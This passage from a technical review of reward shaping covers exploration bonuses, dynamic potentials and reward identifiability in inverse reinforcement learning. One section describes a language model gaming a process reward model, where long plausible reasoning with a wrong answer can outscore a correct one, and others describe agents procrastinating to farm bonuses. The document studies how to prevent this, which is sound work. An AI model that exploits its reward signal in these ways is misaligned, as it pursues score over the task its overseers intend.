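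Adamczyk and colleagues also prove that no static potential produces the same updates, because the estimates change from one round to the next. They show that for a simple learner that estimates only V, the method has the same effect as multiplying the learning rate by 1 + η and dividing the task reward by the same number. Some of the speed-up in such a learner could therefore come from the higher learning rate. Learners that store action values also receive a correction that depends on the advantage, so the method is less directly comparable to this rescaling for them.

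### Results outside the proven range

In a 7 by 7 grid with γ = 0.8, the best η was about three times the proven maximum and reduced the number of update rounds by roughly 20 per cent. The condition is therefore sufficient but evidently not necessary.

The larger test used DQN on 40 Atari games, with γ = 0.99. Adamczyk and colleagues tried six positive values of η from 0.5 to 10, with five runs for each game and value, and compared the best of the six with no shaping. The score improved by more than 10 per cent in 21 games, and more than doubled in 5 of those. In 6 games, even the best value of η scored lower than no shaping. The median score rose from 45 to 60 per cent of human level. Across all games, η = 2 worked best. That is about 400 times the limit in the theorem, and the smallest value they tried was about 100 times the limit.

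So none of these runs tests the convergence theorem. The counts of improved games are somewhat inflated, because the best of six noisy results will often beat a single baseline by luck. The gain in the median is harder to dismiss, but its cause is unclear. Adamczyk and colleagues expected the potential to work better when taken from the slowly updated copy of the network that DQN keeps for stability. Instead, it worked far better with the rapidly changing network, and they have no theoretical explanation for this.

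### What the 2026 framework proves and assumes

Bahrpeyma's unified framework of August 2026 describes these methods as revising the rule for the shaping reward as new information arrives. It is mainly a review. Its central invariance results come from Ng and colleagues and from Devlin and Kudenko, and it adds a careful statement of the conditions under which those results hold and a classification of methods.

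For a changing potential, the theorem assumes a γ below 1 and a task whose transitions and rewards don't respond to the shaping. The program must know each potential at the time of the visit, and pair the potentials as in the example with B. Shaped and unshaped tasks then rank all policies in the same order from a given initial state. But the meaning of "policy" and "state" in that result depends on what drives the potential:

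| What the potential depends on | What the invariance result covers |
|---|---|
| Training time alone | The task with time added to the state |
| A running summary that evolves by Markov rules, such as a belief | The task with that summary added to the state |
| The learner's values, policy or stored data | At most a much larger process that includes the learner itself |
| The whole history, with no adequate summary | Whole histories, not states |
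| Information that arrived after the visit | Nothing, if it changes only one of the paired potentials |

When the potential depends on the learner, the shaping rewards along any one path still telescope if the program pairs their terms correctly. But the same transition can earn different rewards depending on what the learner has stored, so there is no single shaped task over the original states whose optimal policy one could compare with that of the original task. Bahrpeyma therefore warns against using telescoping to claim invariance in the original task.

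The framework also classifies methods by the strongest guarantee that has survived scrutiny. DPBA drops from exact preservation to no formal guarantee, while PIES is classed as recovering the right policy in the limit. Bootstrapped shaping is in the top class, exact preservation, which is in tension with the warning about potentials that depend on the learner. Bahrpeyma explains that the label covers only the structure of the shaping reward, not whether an online learner converges or whether a version with neural networks keeps the guarantee. The convergence proof for bootstrapped shaping by Adamczyk and colleagues is more informative than the label, but it applies only to the tabular case and to the narrow range of η.

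No additive shaping method in the survey both adjusts its shaping according to measured performance and preserves the optimal policies exactly. Bahrpeyma collected the methods by following citations, not by a systematic search, so this gap may partly reflect which methods were included. The framework also does not establish how fast a potential can change before learning becomes unstable. With a neural network, every change to the potential changes the values the network is trained to fit, and the invariance theorem does not limit how often this can happen.

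## Exploration bonuses in potential-based form

A designer who doesn't know where the reward is can't design a useful potential. The usual substitute is an intrinsic reward, a bonus calculated from the agent's experience to make it explore. The simplest kind counts visits and gives a bonus of α/n on the nth visit to a state, where α sets the size of the bonus. A curiosity bonus is the error of a second network that predicts what the agent will see next. Random network distillation (RND) uses the error of a network trained to match the output of a fixed random network. This error is large in states unlike those the agent has already seen.

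All these bonuses depend on the agent's history. With α = 1, the same move from s to s′ earns a bonus of 1 the first time and 0.5 the second, so no function F(s, a, s′) can describe the bonus, and the theorem for fixed potentials doesn't apply. Some programs count visits over all of training, while others reset the counts each episode. *Reward Structure Shapes the Interaction Between Episodic Exploration and Neural Memory* (2026) tests two per-episode bonuses, E3B and NovelD, and notes that neither is potential-based, so both may change the optimal policy.

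### Flickering screens and procrastination

*Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* describes the standard example, the "noisy TV". Yuri Burda and colleagues placed a screen showing random images in a simulated maze and rewarded the agent for reaching states it could not predict. The images never became predictable, so the bonus never ran out, and the agent could become "addicted" to watching.

Count bonuses have a similar weakness. In an example from *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (2026), the agent can either make an informative inspection or keep a changing display switched on. The bonus for an observation is one divided by the square root of its count. The display produces more varied observations, so if the score covers at least 64 steps, every policy that maximises the bonus skips the inspection.

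A bonus can also distort a task that contains no such distraction. *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Gupta and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that procrastinates. Suppose the agent is one step from a goal worth 1 and has visited its present square n times in this episode. Waiting one step reduces the goal's discounted value by 1 − γ and earns a bonus of α/(n + 1). With γ = 0.995 and α = 0.025, the loss is 0.005 and the first bonus is 0.0125, so an agent that has just arrived (n = 1) should wait three steps before it finishes. With γ = 0.99 and α = 0.005, the loss is 0.01 and the first bonus is only 0.0025, so it should finish at once. A higher γ makes procrastination more attractive because each wait reduces the goal's value by less.

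*On Efficient Bayesian Exploration in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) recommends bonuses that fade to zero once the agent has learned its environment. A bonus based on a count that restarts in each episode never fades this way. The designer could instead reduce α during training, much as PIES reduces the weight of advice, but the agent then loses the bonus whether or not it has finished exploring.

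### Paying the bonuses and taking them back

Forbes and colleagues' method, potential-based intrinsic motivation (PBIM), keeps the bonuses but subtracts them all on the last step of the episode. The agent's objective discounts that step more heavily than earlier ones, so PBIM has to subtract more than it gave. In an episode whose last step is N − 1, it must subtract 1/γ^(N−1−n) times the bonus given at step n.

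Suppose γ = 0.9 and an agent enters three new squares, earning a bonus of 1 each time. The episode ends on its fourth step, step 3:

| Step of the bonus | Bonus | Bonus, discounted to the start | Repayment on step 3 | Repayment, discounted to the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/0.9³ = 1.3717 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1/0.9² = 1.2346 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.81 | 1/0.9 = 1.1111 | 0.81 |
| Sum | 3 | 2.71 | 3.7174 | 2.71 |

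If the program ignored the discount and deducted only 3, the deduction would be worth 0.729 × 3 = 2.187 at the start, and the agent would keep 0.523. If the agent delayed the end of the episode by 20 steps without collecting another bonus, the deduction would be worth only 0.27, and the agent would keep 2.44. The error therefore rewards the agent both for collecting bonuses and for making the episode longer.

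The proof starts by writing the bonuses as differences in potential. Let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end. Then the bonus at step t is F_t = U_t − γU_{t+1}, which is matched shaping with Φ_t = −U_t. The program doesn't need these potentials in advance because it uses only their differences, which are the bonuses.

Ordinary exploration bonuses can still change the optimal policy when written in potential-based form, because their telescoping sum leaves −Φ₀ = U₀, which depends on the agent's future actions. Setting the terminal potential to zero, as Grześ does, does not remove U₀. PBIM instead sets the final potential to −U₀/γ^N, so the boundary term γ^NΦ_N equals −U₀ and cancels it.

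The cancellation also has to work partway through an episode. In the example, once the agent has received its first bonus, the remaining bonuses and the offsetting penalty have a discounted total of −1/0.9 = −1.11. If the agent returns to a familiar square and receives a bonus of 0.5 instead of 1, the penalty shrinks to match, and the total is still −1.11. In general, the total from any step onward depends only on earlier bonuses, which the agent can no longer change.

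This argument assumes that no bonus depends on actions the agent takes later. Forbes and colleagues note that counts, curiosity and RND meet this condition but empowerment generally doesn't. Empowerment rewards an agent for being in states where its actions strongly influence what happens next, and the size of this bonus depends partly on those future actions.

The total of −1.11 also depends on how the agent reached its current state. As with look-back advice, a learner that stores one value per state and action mixes estimates from different histories, so it can compare actions incorrectly during training.

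PBIM depends on the agent being slow to learn that its exploration bonuses are later subtracted. A critic that could see the whole history and had learned to predict the subtraction perfectly would cancel the bonuses out of the advantage estimates, and they would no longer encourage exploration. Forbes and colleagues therefore subtract the bonuses at the very end of the episode, so that the agent follows them for a while before learning that they add nothing overall.

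Cancelling the exploration bonuses at the end of an episode may teach the agent to avoid the places where episodes end, including the goal. The bonuses are usually positive, so the agent sees many small rewards and then one large penalty. A normalised version of PBIM subtracts the average bonus seen earlier in training from each bonus before the last step, then cancels the adjusted bonuses at the last step. The expected final adjustment is then about zero.

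### How large the repayment becomes

The deduction that cancels a bonus grows exponentially with the length of the episode. In an episode of 640 steps with γ = 0.99, the deduction for a bonus from the first step is 615 times the size of the bonus. Even a bonus of 0.005 leads to a deduction of 3.1, about three times a goal reward of 1. Discounted to the start, the deduction is only 0.005, but a learner that updates its estimates from single rewards has to handle the full 3.1.

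The same growth magnifies any mismatch between the learner's discount factor and the one used to deduct the bonus later. If a designer raises the learner's γ from 0.99 to 0.995 but leaves the old value in the code that deducts the bonus, the agent loses 25 times that first bonus, after discounting. If the two values are swapped, it keeps 96 per cent of the bonus.

### Choosing when to repay

Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), which *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* introduces, lets the designer choose an earlier repayment. A matching function m(t, i) gives the share of the bonus from step i that the program repays on step t. The reward on step t becomes

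F_t − Σ γ^(i−t) F_i m(t, i)

where the sum runs over all steps i up to and including t. The shares for each bonus must add up to 1 by the end of the episode, and the program may not repay a bonus before the agent has received it. As in PBIM, the bonus itself must not depend on future actions.

Subtracting each bonus on the step where it arrives would cancel it, and subtracting all of them on the last step gives PBIM. The program can instead subtract each bonus D steps after it arrives, or at the end of the episode if that comes first. With D = 10 and γ = 0.99, it subtracts at most 1.11 times the original bonus to offset discounting, however long the episode.

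With D = 1, the three bonuses in the example become rewards of 1, −0.11, −0.11 and −1.11, which again have a discounted total of 0. The agent gains on its first move into new territory but loses slightly on each further step there, even though each step reaches a new square.

The paper also claims that GRM covers every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies. This is slightly too strong, because GRM rewards always have a discounted total of 0 from the start, whereas matched shaping with a terminal potential of zero has a total of −Φ(s₀). The proof assumes that the program never repays a bonus in full on the step where it arrives, but the program has to do so when a bonus arrives on the last step. The difference in totals is harmless in practice, since the agent can't influence Φ(s₀).

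In *BAMDP Shaping* (2025), Lidayan and colleagues extend the theory to potentials that depend on what the agent has learned so far as well as on where it is. They prove that such potentials resist reward hacking in ordinary reinforcement learning if they are bounded and never decrease, and they demonstrate the method in Mountain Car.

### The key and the door

Forbes and colleagues tested PBIM on DoorKey, a MiniGrid task in which the agent has to pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal worth 1 within 640 steps. The agent used PPO with a memory and saw at most a 7-by-7 area. It received a bonus of α/n for its nth visit in an episode to each combination of position and key possession. The later paper added GRM. These are the average episode lengths at the end of 10 million training steps, where shorter is better:

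| Reward scheme | γ = 0.99, α = 0.005 | γ = 0.995, α = 0.02 | γ = 0.995, α = 0.025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 35.9 | 634.8 | 634.8 |
| Plain bonus | 37.3 | 60.5 | 62.0 |
| PBIM | 37.1 | 635.9 | 634.7 |
| PBIM, normalised | 36.4 | 51.8 | 51.2 |
| GRM, D = 10 | 37.4 | 37.6 | 37.6 |
| GRM, D = 10, normalised | 36.8 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| GRM, D = 1 | 36.2 | 634.5 | 35.7 |
| GRM, D = 1, normalised | 36.9 | 36.3 | 37.5 |

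At γ = 0.995, the agent needed a bonus to learn the task, but with the plain bonus it took about 25 more steps per episode than the best agents, as the procrastination argument predicts. Unnormalised PBIM failed completely. Normalised PBIM learned the task after 1.26 million steps in the last setting, compared with 6.07 million for the plain bonus, but its agent still wasted about 15 steps per episode. Both versions of GRM with D = 10 and the normalised version with D = 1 ended with short episodes in all three settings. The D = 1 version learned more slowly than the other two, and at γ = 0.99 it took even longer to learn than the agent without a bonus.

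The failure of unnormalised GRM with D = 1 in the middle column is harder to explain. The paper attributes it to the small loss on each step in new territory, which is (1 − γ)/γ times the bonus. But that loss, relative to the bonus, is only about half as large at γ = 0.995 as at γ = 0.99, where the scheme worked. The scheme also worked again when α rose to 0.025. Each entry appears to come from one training run with 16 parallel copies of the environment, so the failure may be due to chance.

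### Two sets of cliff experiments

The second test used a task that needs no bonus. A Q-learning agent walks along a cliff to a goal worth 100, losing 1 per step and 100 if it falls. Forbes and colleagues added an RND bonus designed not to fade. In the 2024 experiments, agents with plain RND or unnormalised PBIM never reached the goal in 4,000 episodes, while agents with normalised PBIM did as well as those with no bonus.

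The rerun in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* gave a milder result. Agents trained for 5,000 episodes, and their random exploration faded much faster. Plain RND now reached the goal, but it took about 4,000 episodes to catch up, while the agent without a bonus found the best route in about 500. In final tests, only the agent without a bonus and the two GRM agents with D = 1 took the 13-step route in all ten runs. Even normalised PBIM sometimes took longer. All the PBIM and GRM agents had the same optimal policy, but some had not found it when training stopped.

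A longer cliff, 50 squares wide, was meant to show that bonuses help when rewards are rare. In the first experiment, the agent with PBIM earned significantly more than the agent without a bonus, but no agent learned a stable route. In the rerun, the agent without a bonus earned about 48 out of a possible 49, so the task no longer required a bonus.

### Allowing bonuses to differ between actions

PBIM and GRM make the discounted total of the bonuses independent of what the agent does. Forbes, Wang and colleagues (2025) drop this requirement in *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping*. They argue that GRM and PIES are unsuitable for tasks with long episodes and difficult exploration, and test their alternative, ADOPS, on Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with very rare rewards.

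ADOPS changes a bonus only as much as necessary to keep the task's best actions optimal. Suppose the best action is worth 1 in the task and leads to bonuses worth 0.2, while another is worth 0.4 and leads to bonuses worth 1. The totals are 1.2 and 1.4, so the agent would choose the second action. GRM would remove the whole difference between the bonuses. ADOPS only has to lower the second action's bonuses to just under 0.8, and if the original totals had been in the right order, it could have left both actions' bonuses unchanged.

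The program therefore has to determine which action is better in the task itself. The 2025 method relies on critic networks for this, so a poor critic can lead to a poor correction. The values that ADOPS compares must also use the same discount as the agent's objective. The guarantee covers only the optimal policies. Matched shaping preserves the ranking of all policies, but ADOPS may leave a bad policy ranked above a mediocre one.

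### Scoring the steps of a language model's reasoning

*Preventing Process Reward Model Hacking When Training Large Language Models* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias et al., 2026) adapts GRM and ADOPS to language models that receive a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. The bonuses come from a process reward model, a second network that scores each line of reasoning. With these bonuses, a model could earn more from a long, plausible argument with a wrong answer than from a short one with the right answer.

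Their version of GRM assumes γ = 1 and subtracts the average line score in a response from the score of each line. The scores then sum to 0 for every response, and no repayment grows with length. But the average includes lines that the model has yet to write, so this version does not meet one of GRM's conditions on future actions.

For example, suppose two responses share their first two lines, each scored 1. The first continues with two more lines scored 1 and is wrong, while the second continues with two lines scored −1 and is correct. Over the whole response, the rewards total 0 and 1, so the correct response ranks higher. From the third line onwards, they total 0 and −2 + 1 = −1, so the wrong response ranks higher. The method is therefore safe if the learner credits every line with the total for the whole response, but not if it credits each line only with the rewards that follow.

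The adapted ADOPS needs no critic, because the program can compare finished responses. It raises the total of every correct response to a common level and keeps the total of every wrong response slightly below that level.

Forbes and colleagues checked GRM and ADOPS on about 84,000 existing responses to 5,750 questions. With the original scores, 3.2 per cent of the responses were wrong but had the highest total for their question, and 44.8 per cent were correct but had a lower total. The second figure overstates the danger because it includes correct responses outscored only by other correct ones. An earlier correction called DELTA reduced the second figure to 0.6 per cent but raised the first to 13.5 per cent. GRM and ADOPS reduced both to zero, as their formulas guarantee for complete responses. The check involved no training, so it does not show whether the corrected scores still help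 a model to learn.

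## Learned reward functions and the discount they assume

A designer who adds a shaping reward knows which part of the total belongs to the task. But when a program learns a reward function from someone's behaviour, no amount of observed behaviour can show whether the learned reward contains a shaping term, because matched shaping leaves behaviour unchanged.

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers a reward function from the policy of an observed agent, the demonstrator. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) distinguish two reasons for using IRL. One is imitation, where the learned reward only has to help a program copy the demonstrator. The other is to find out what the demonstrator wants, which requires the reward itself to be correct.

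Either way, the program needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how the demonstrator's policy follows from its reward. Three models are common, and all of them contain a discount. An optimal demonstrator always takes a best action. A Boltzmann-rational one takes action a with probability proportional to exp(βQ∗(s, a)), so it makes mistakes, but worse ones are rarer. A maximum-causal-entropy demonstrator maximises its reward plus a bonus for keeping its choices random.

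Suppose a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with γ = 0.9 and β = 1 chooses between a reward of 8 now and a reward of 10 three steps later. The action values are 8 and 7.29, so the demonstrator takes the 8 with a probability of 67 per cent. A shaping term with the same γ would lower both values by Φ(s) and leave that probability unchanged. A program that infers the reward from the demonstrator's choices therefore can't distinguish R from R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s), for any potential Φ. The γ in this term is the discount that the program attributes to the demonstrator.

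### A reward learned at 0.9 and used at 0.99

Suppose a program correctly assumes that the demonstrator's discount is 0.9, and learns a reward that contains a hidden shaping term. A designer then trains an agent on it with a discount of 0.99. The learned reward is

R + 0.9Φ(s′) − Φ(s) = R + [0.99Φ(s′) − Φ(s)] − 0.09Φ(s′)

so the agent has a residual reward of −0.09Φ(s′) on every step. By the earlier bound, this can change the gap between two policies in a continuing task by up to 0.09/(1 − 0.99) = 9 times the range of Φ.

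For example, suppose a demonstrator in state A can stay for a reward of 0 or exit for a reward of −5, and it stays. With a hidden potential of 10 in A and 0 after the exit, the learned reward at a discount factor of 0.9 is 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1 for staying and −5 − 10 = −15 for exiting. This looks plausible, as if the demonstrator stays in a slightly unpleasant place because leaving is worse. At 0.9, staying forever is worth −10, which is better than −15, so the learned reward is consistent with the behaviour. At 0.99, staying forever is worth −100, so the agent exits. Under the true reward, staying is better by 5 at both discount factors. At 0.99, the learned reward makes exiting better by 85, so the hidden potential has changed the difference by 90, the most the bound allows.

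A longer horizon can also change the best policy for a perfectly learned reward, as in the choice between 8 now and 10 later. That change is correct if the designer wants a more patient agent. Isolating the error caused by the hidden term therefore requires comparing the learned reward with the true reward at the new discount, rather than with the demonstrator's behaviour.

The two effects can cancel. Suppose the hidden potential is 7 in each of the three states on the way to the later reward, and 0 elsewhere. At 0.99, the residual rewards lower the value of waiting from 9.70 to 7.83, so the agent takes the 8, as the demonstrator did. An agent with the demonstrator's preferences and a discount of 0.99 would have waited, although the matching choice makes it look as if this agent learned those preferences well.

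### Which data can reveal a hidden potential

Other kinds of data are less ambiguous than behaviour. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which changes to a reward each kind leaves undetected, assuming unlimited data and a correct model of how the data arise. These are their results for potential shaping, with potentials of zero in terminal states:

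| What the program observes | Hidden potentials that it cannot detect |
|---|---|
| The set of optimal actions in every state | Any |
| A Boltzmann-rational or maximum-causal-entropy policy | Any |
| The exact returns of complete runs | Any that is zero in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons between complete runs | Any that has the same value in all starting states |
| Noisy comparisons between fragments of runs | None |
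| Exact action values | None |

The rows on complete runs follow from telescoping. The intermediate potentials cancel, so shaping changes a run's return by −Φ(s₀). Exact returns therefore show a nonzero potential at the start, and comparisons show a difference in potential between two starting states, but neither gives any information about the potentials in between.

Fragments are more informative because they can be as short as one step. In the model that Skalse and colleagues analyse, a person comparing two fragments usually prefers the one with the higher return, but makes more mistakes when the returns are close. With β = 1, the person prefers a single step with a reward of 1 to an empty fragment 73 per cent of the time. If a hidden term lowered that reward to −1, the figure would be 27 per cent. The size of each reward can therefore be worked out from these frequencies, and a reward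 learned this way has no hidden term that could change the best policy under a new discount. But this result depends on the exact form of the mistakes. A person who never made any would reveal only how the fragments rank, which is not always enough to find the best policy when outcomes are random.

The catalogue also covers uses of a learned reward, such as computing an optimal policy or action values. A hidden potential in the reward shifts the action values, but it does not change the optimal policy as long as the discount and the environment are the ones assumed in learning.

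If the environment and the discount are fixed, the optimal policies survive a much wider set of changes than shaping. To construct one, choose any function Ψ of the state as the new optimal value function. Then set the new reward R₂ so that, for every state and action,

E[R₂(s, a, s′) + γΨ(s′)] ≤ Ψ(s)

with equality for exactly those actions that were optimal before. If Ψ is zero everywhere, the best actions earn 0 on average and all others earn any negative amount. In state A, exiting could cost 0.01 or 1,000, and a demonstrator that always acts optimally would behave in the same way. The program then learns which policy is best but not how the others rank.

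Fewer changes to a reward preserve its whole ranking of policies. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) prove that two rewards rank all policies the same way in a given environment exactly when some combination of three operations turns one into the other. The operations are matched shaping, multiplication by a positive number, and moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing its average. For example, a fair coin toss can give a reward of 1 either way, or 2 for heads and 0 for tails.

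Learning a reward that depends only on the state and the action doesn't remove the ambiguity. Skalse and Abate point out that the hidden term can then take the form γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s), where E[Φ(s′)] is the average potential of the next state.

### When the program assumes the wrong discount

In practice, nobody is likely to know the demonstrator's discount exactly. Skalse and Abate mention that published estimates of how people discount future rewards vary fairly widely.

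The resulting error can be modest, and it shrinks as the assumed discount approaches the true one. Suppose the program is given the immediate reward, 8, and has to infer the later one, which is really 10. A Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with a discount of 0.91 values waiting at 7.54. The program, which assumes a discount of 0.9, infers a later reward of 7.54/0.729 = 10.3. If the demonstrator's discount were 0.99, the program would infer 13.3.

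A wrong discount doesn't matter for imitation. The program searches for a reward that produces the observed policy at whatever discount it assumes. An agent that optimises the learned reward at the same discount will reproduce the behaviour, so checking whether it does can't reveal that the discount was wrong.

In 2022, Skalse and Abate proved that a program that assumes the wrong discount is not guaranteed to learn a reward with exactly the right optimal policies. They thought the policies would probably be similar if the assumed discount was close to the correct one, but their 2024 paper shows that this is not guaranteed either.

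For the later result, Skalse and Abate measure how much two rewards differ using a distance introduced in *STARC* (2023). The distance runs from 0 to 1 and itself depends on a discount. It is 0 when the rewards rank all policies the same way and 1 when they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of rewards are roughly unrelated, with a distance close to 0.5. A behavioural model is ε-robust to a particular error if, among other conditions, every reward the program could learn despite that error is within ε of the true one.

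Their theorem applies to any behavioural model f_γ that gives the same policy for all rewards that differ by potential shaping with γ, which includes all three common models. If γ₁ and γ₂ differ at all, f_γ₁ is not ε-robust to data from f_γ₂ for any ε below 0.5. This holds for any discount γ₃ used in the distance, and in every environment where at least one choice of action affects what happens next.

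Skalse and Abate explain the idea with three states. From s₀, the agent can go to s₂ directly or through s₁. They add γ₁x to the reward for going from s₀ to s₁ and subtract x from the reward for going from s₁ to s₂. This is shaping with a potential of x in s₁, so an agent with discount γ₁ behaves as before. For an agent with discount γ₂, the value of the detour changes by (γ₁ − γ₂)x. If γ₁ = 0.9 and γ₂ = 0.91, the change is −0.01x. This is small when x is small, but nothing in the data limits x. At x = 1,000 the change is −10, and a larger x can outweigh everything else in the reward.

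The limit of 0.5 arises because two different true rewards can produce the same behaviour. Suppose the demonstrator's discount is 0.91, the program assumes 0.9, and the distance is computed with 0.9. Two true rewards that differ by shaping at 0.91 produce the same behaviour, so the program could learn the same reward from either. But the distance between them can be 1, in which case any learned reward is at least 0.5 from one of them. If the distance is computed with 0.91 instead, the program could learn either of two rewards that differ by shaping at 0.9, because they fit the data equally well under its assumed discount, but these can be at distance 1 from each other.

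Using a learned reward at a new discount is no safer even if the program knew the demonstrator's discount exactly. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that in this case, for the same models and environments, the set of rewards that fit the observed behaviour has a diameter of 1, the largest possible.

A wrong temperature β, by contrast, does not change the ranking of policies. If the program assumes a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator with twice the true β, it learns rewards half as large, and halving every reward leaves the ranking the same.

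These worst-case results show that behaviour alone doesn't rule out a badly wrong reward, not that a typical program would choose one. A program designed to favour small or simple rewards may never evaluate a potential of 1,000. The problem disappears in an extreme case given by Skalse and Abate, where only one transition has a nonzero reward, because the discount then no longer affects which policies are optimal. Any such restriction helps only if the true reward satisfies it, and the demonstrator's behaviour can't confirm that.

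The problem also arises without exponential discounting, which multiplies by the same γ for each step of delay. Many behavioural studies find that hyperbolic discounting describes people better. One version gives a reward after t steps a weight of 1/(1 + t), so a reward one step away counts for 0.5. In the example with three states, adding 0.5x to the detour's first reward and subtracting x from its second doesn't change the choice of a demonstrator who discounts this way, but it changes the detour's value by −0.4x for an agent with γ = 0.9. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) uses a free parameter x in the same way to construct rewards that lead such a demonstrator to behave identically but have different optimal policies under exponential discounting.

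### Behaviour under two discounts

A potential that has no effect on behaviour at one discount factor γ usually affects it at another, so a program could also get help finding the true reward by observing two demonstrators who have the same reward but discount differently.

In state A, a hidden term that doesn't affect a demonstrator with γ = 0.9 adds −0.1Φ(A) for staying and −Φ(A) for exiting. To leave a demonstrator with γ = 0.99 unaffected, it must add −0.01Φ̃(A) for staying and −Φ̃(A) for exiting, where the potential Φ̃ may differ from Φ. If the same term affects neither demonstrator, the amounts for exiting require Φ̃(A) = Φ(A). The amounts for staying then require 0.1Φ(A) = 0.01Φ(A), so Φ(A) = 0 and the hidden term adds nothing in state A.

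Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, give the general condition. They assume maximum-causal-entropy demonstrators and a reward that depends on the state and action. With the same transition probabilities for both demonstrators, and discounts γ and γ̃, they consider all functions w and w̃ for which

w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃E[w̃(s′)]

in every state and for every action. Each side is a shaping term with its sign reversed, so a solution is a change to the reward that neither demonstrator's behaviour would reveal. Constant functions always solve the equation. If every solution has at least one constant function, the two policies together determine the reward up to a constant, which has no effect on the ranking of policies in a continuing task.

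Whether the condition holds depends on the environment. Cao and colleagues show that a second discount is always enough in linear-quadratic problems, where the state responds linearly to the action and the penalty grows with the square of the deviation. A second discount isn't enough on the chessboard from the earlier discussion of harmless mismatches. Every move there changes the colour of the agent's square, so a reward that depends only on colour is a shaping term at both discounts, though it is again harmless.

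The method needs two demonstrators with the same reward function, and the program must know both of their discount factors. If it has to guess them, it may again infer the reward using the wrong discount.

### Comparing learned rewards

Researchers often want to know whether two learned rewards are equivalent, or how close a learned reward is to a known one. Subtracting one from the other is misleading, because rewards that differ by matched shaping can be numerically very different. Comparison methods therefore remove shaping first, which requires a discount.

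EPIC, which Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed, does this by adding a shaping term of its own. Let m(s) be the average reward for leaving s when the action and the next state are drawn at random from fixed distributions, and let m̄ be the average of m over states. EPIC replaces R by

R(s, a, s′) + γm(s′) − m(s) − γm̄

and then measures how strongly the results for the two rewards correlate. If R contains a hidden potential, m contains it with the opposite sign, so the two cancel. They cancel only if the discounts match. If the hidden term has discount γ₁ and EPIC uses γ₂, a short calculation shows that

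(γ₁ − γ₂)(Φ(s′) − Φ̄)

remains, where Φ̄ is the average potential. This is the residual reward with its average removed. For 0.9 and 0.99, it is −0.09(Φ(s′) − Φ̄), and a large enough potential will dominate the comparison.

Skalse and Abate instead reject EPIC because it is sensitive to moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action, which doesn't affect behaviour when the transition probabilities are fixed. Their STARC distance is unaffected by both this change and shaping with γ. To calculate it, they find the reward with the smallest sum of squares among all those that can be reached from R by these two changes, and scale it to length 1. They do the same for the other reward and take half the distance between the two results. A small STARC distance guarantees that an agent loses little by optimising one reward instead of the other, but only at the γ used in the calculation.

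Three rewards for state A show what happens with another γ:

| Reward function | Staying | Exiting | Best action at 0.9 | Best action at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | −5 | Stay | Stay |
| Original plus shaping at 0.9, Φ(A) = 10 | −1 | −15 | Stay | Exit |
| Original plus shaping at 0.99, Φ(A) = −10 | 0.1 | 5 | Exit | Stay |

Because there is only one decision to make, any two of these rewards rank all policies either in the same order or in opposite orders. Computed with a discount of 0.9, the STARC distance from the original reward is 0 for the second reward and 1 for the third. With a discount of 0.99, the two distances are swapped. A distance computed with the wrong discount can therefore indicate a complete reversal that doesn't exist or miss one that does.

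Jenner and colleagues give a rule for picking a single reward from each set of rewards that differ by potential shaping. The rule also depends on γ, because γ determines which rewards belong to a set. Picking one reward makes learned rewards easier to compare, but doesn't recover the demonstrator's own. At γ = 0.9, the first two rewards in the table belong to the same set, so the rule returns the same reward whichever of them the demonstrator had. An agent that optimises that reward at γ = 0.99 may behave differently from one that optimises the demonstrator's.
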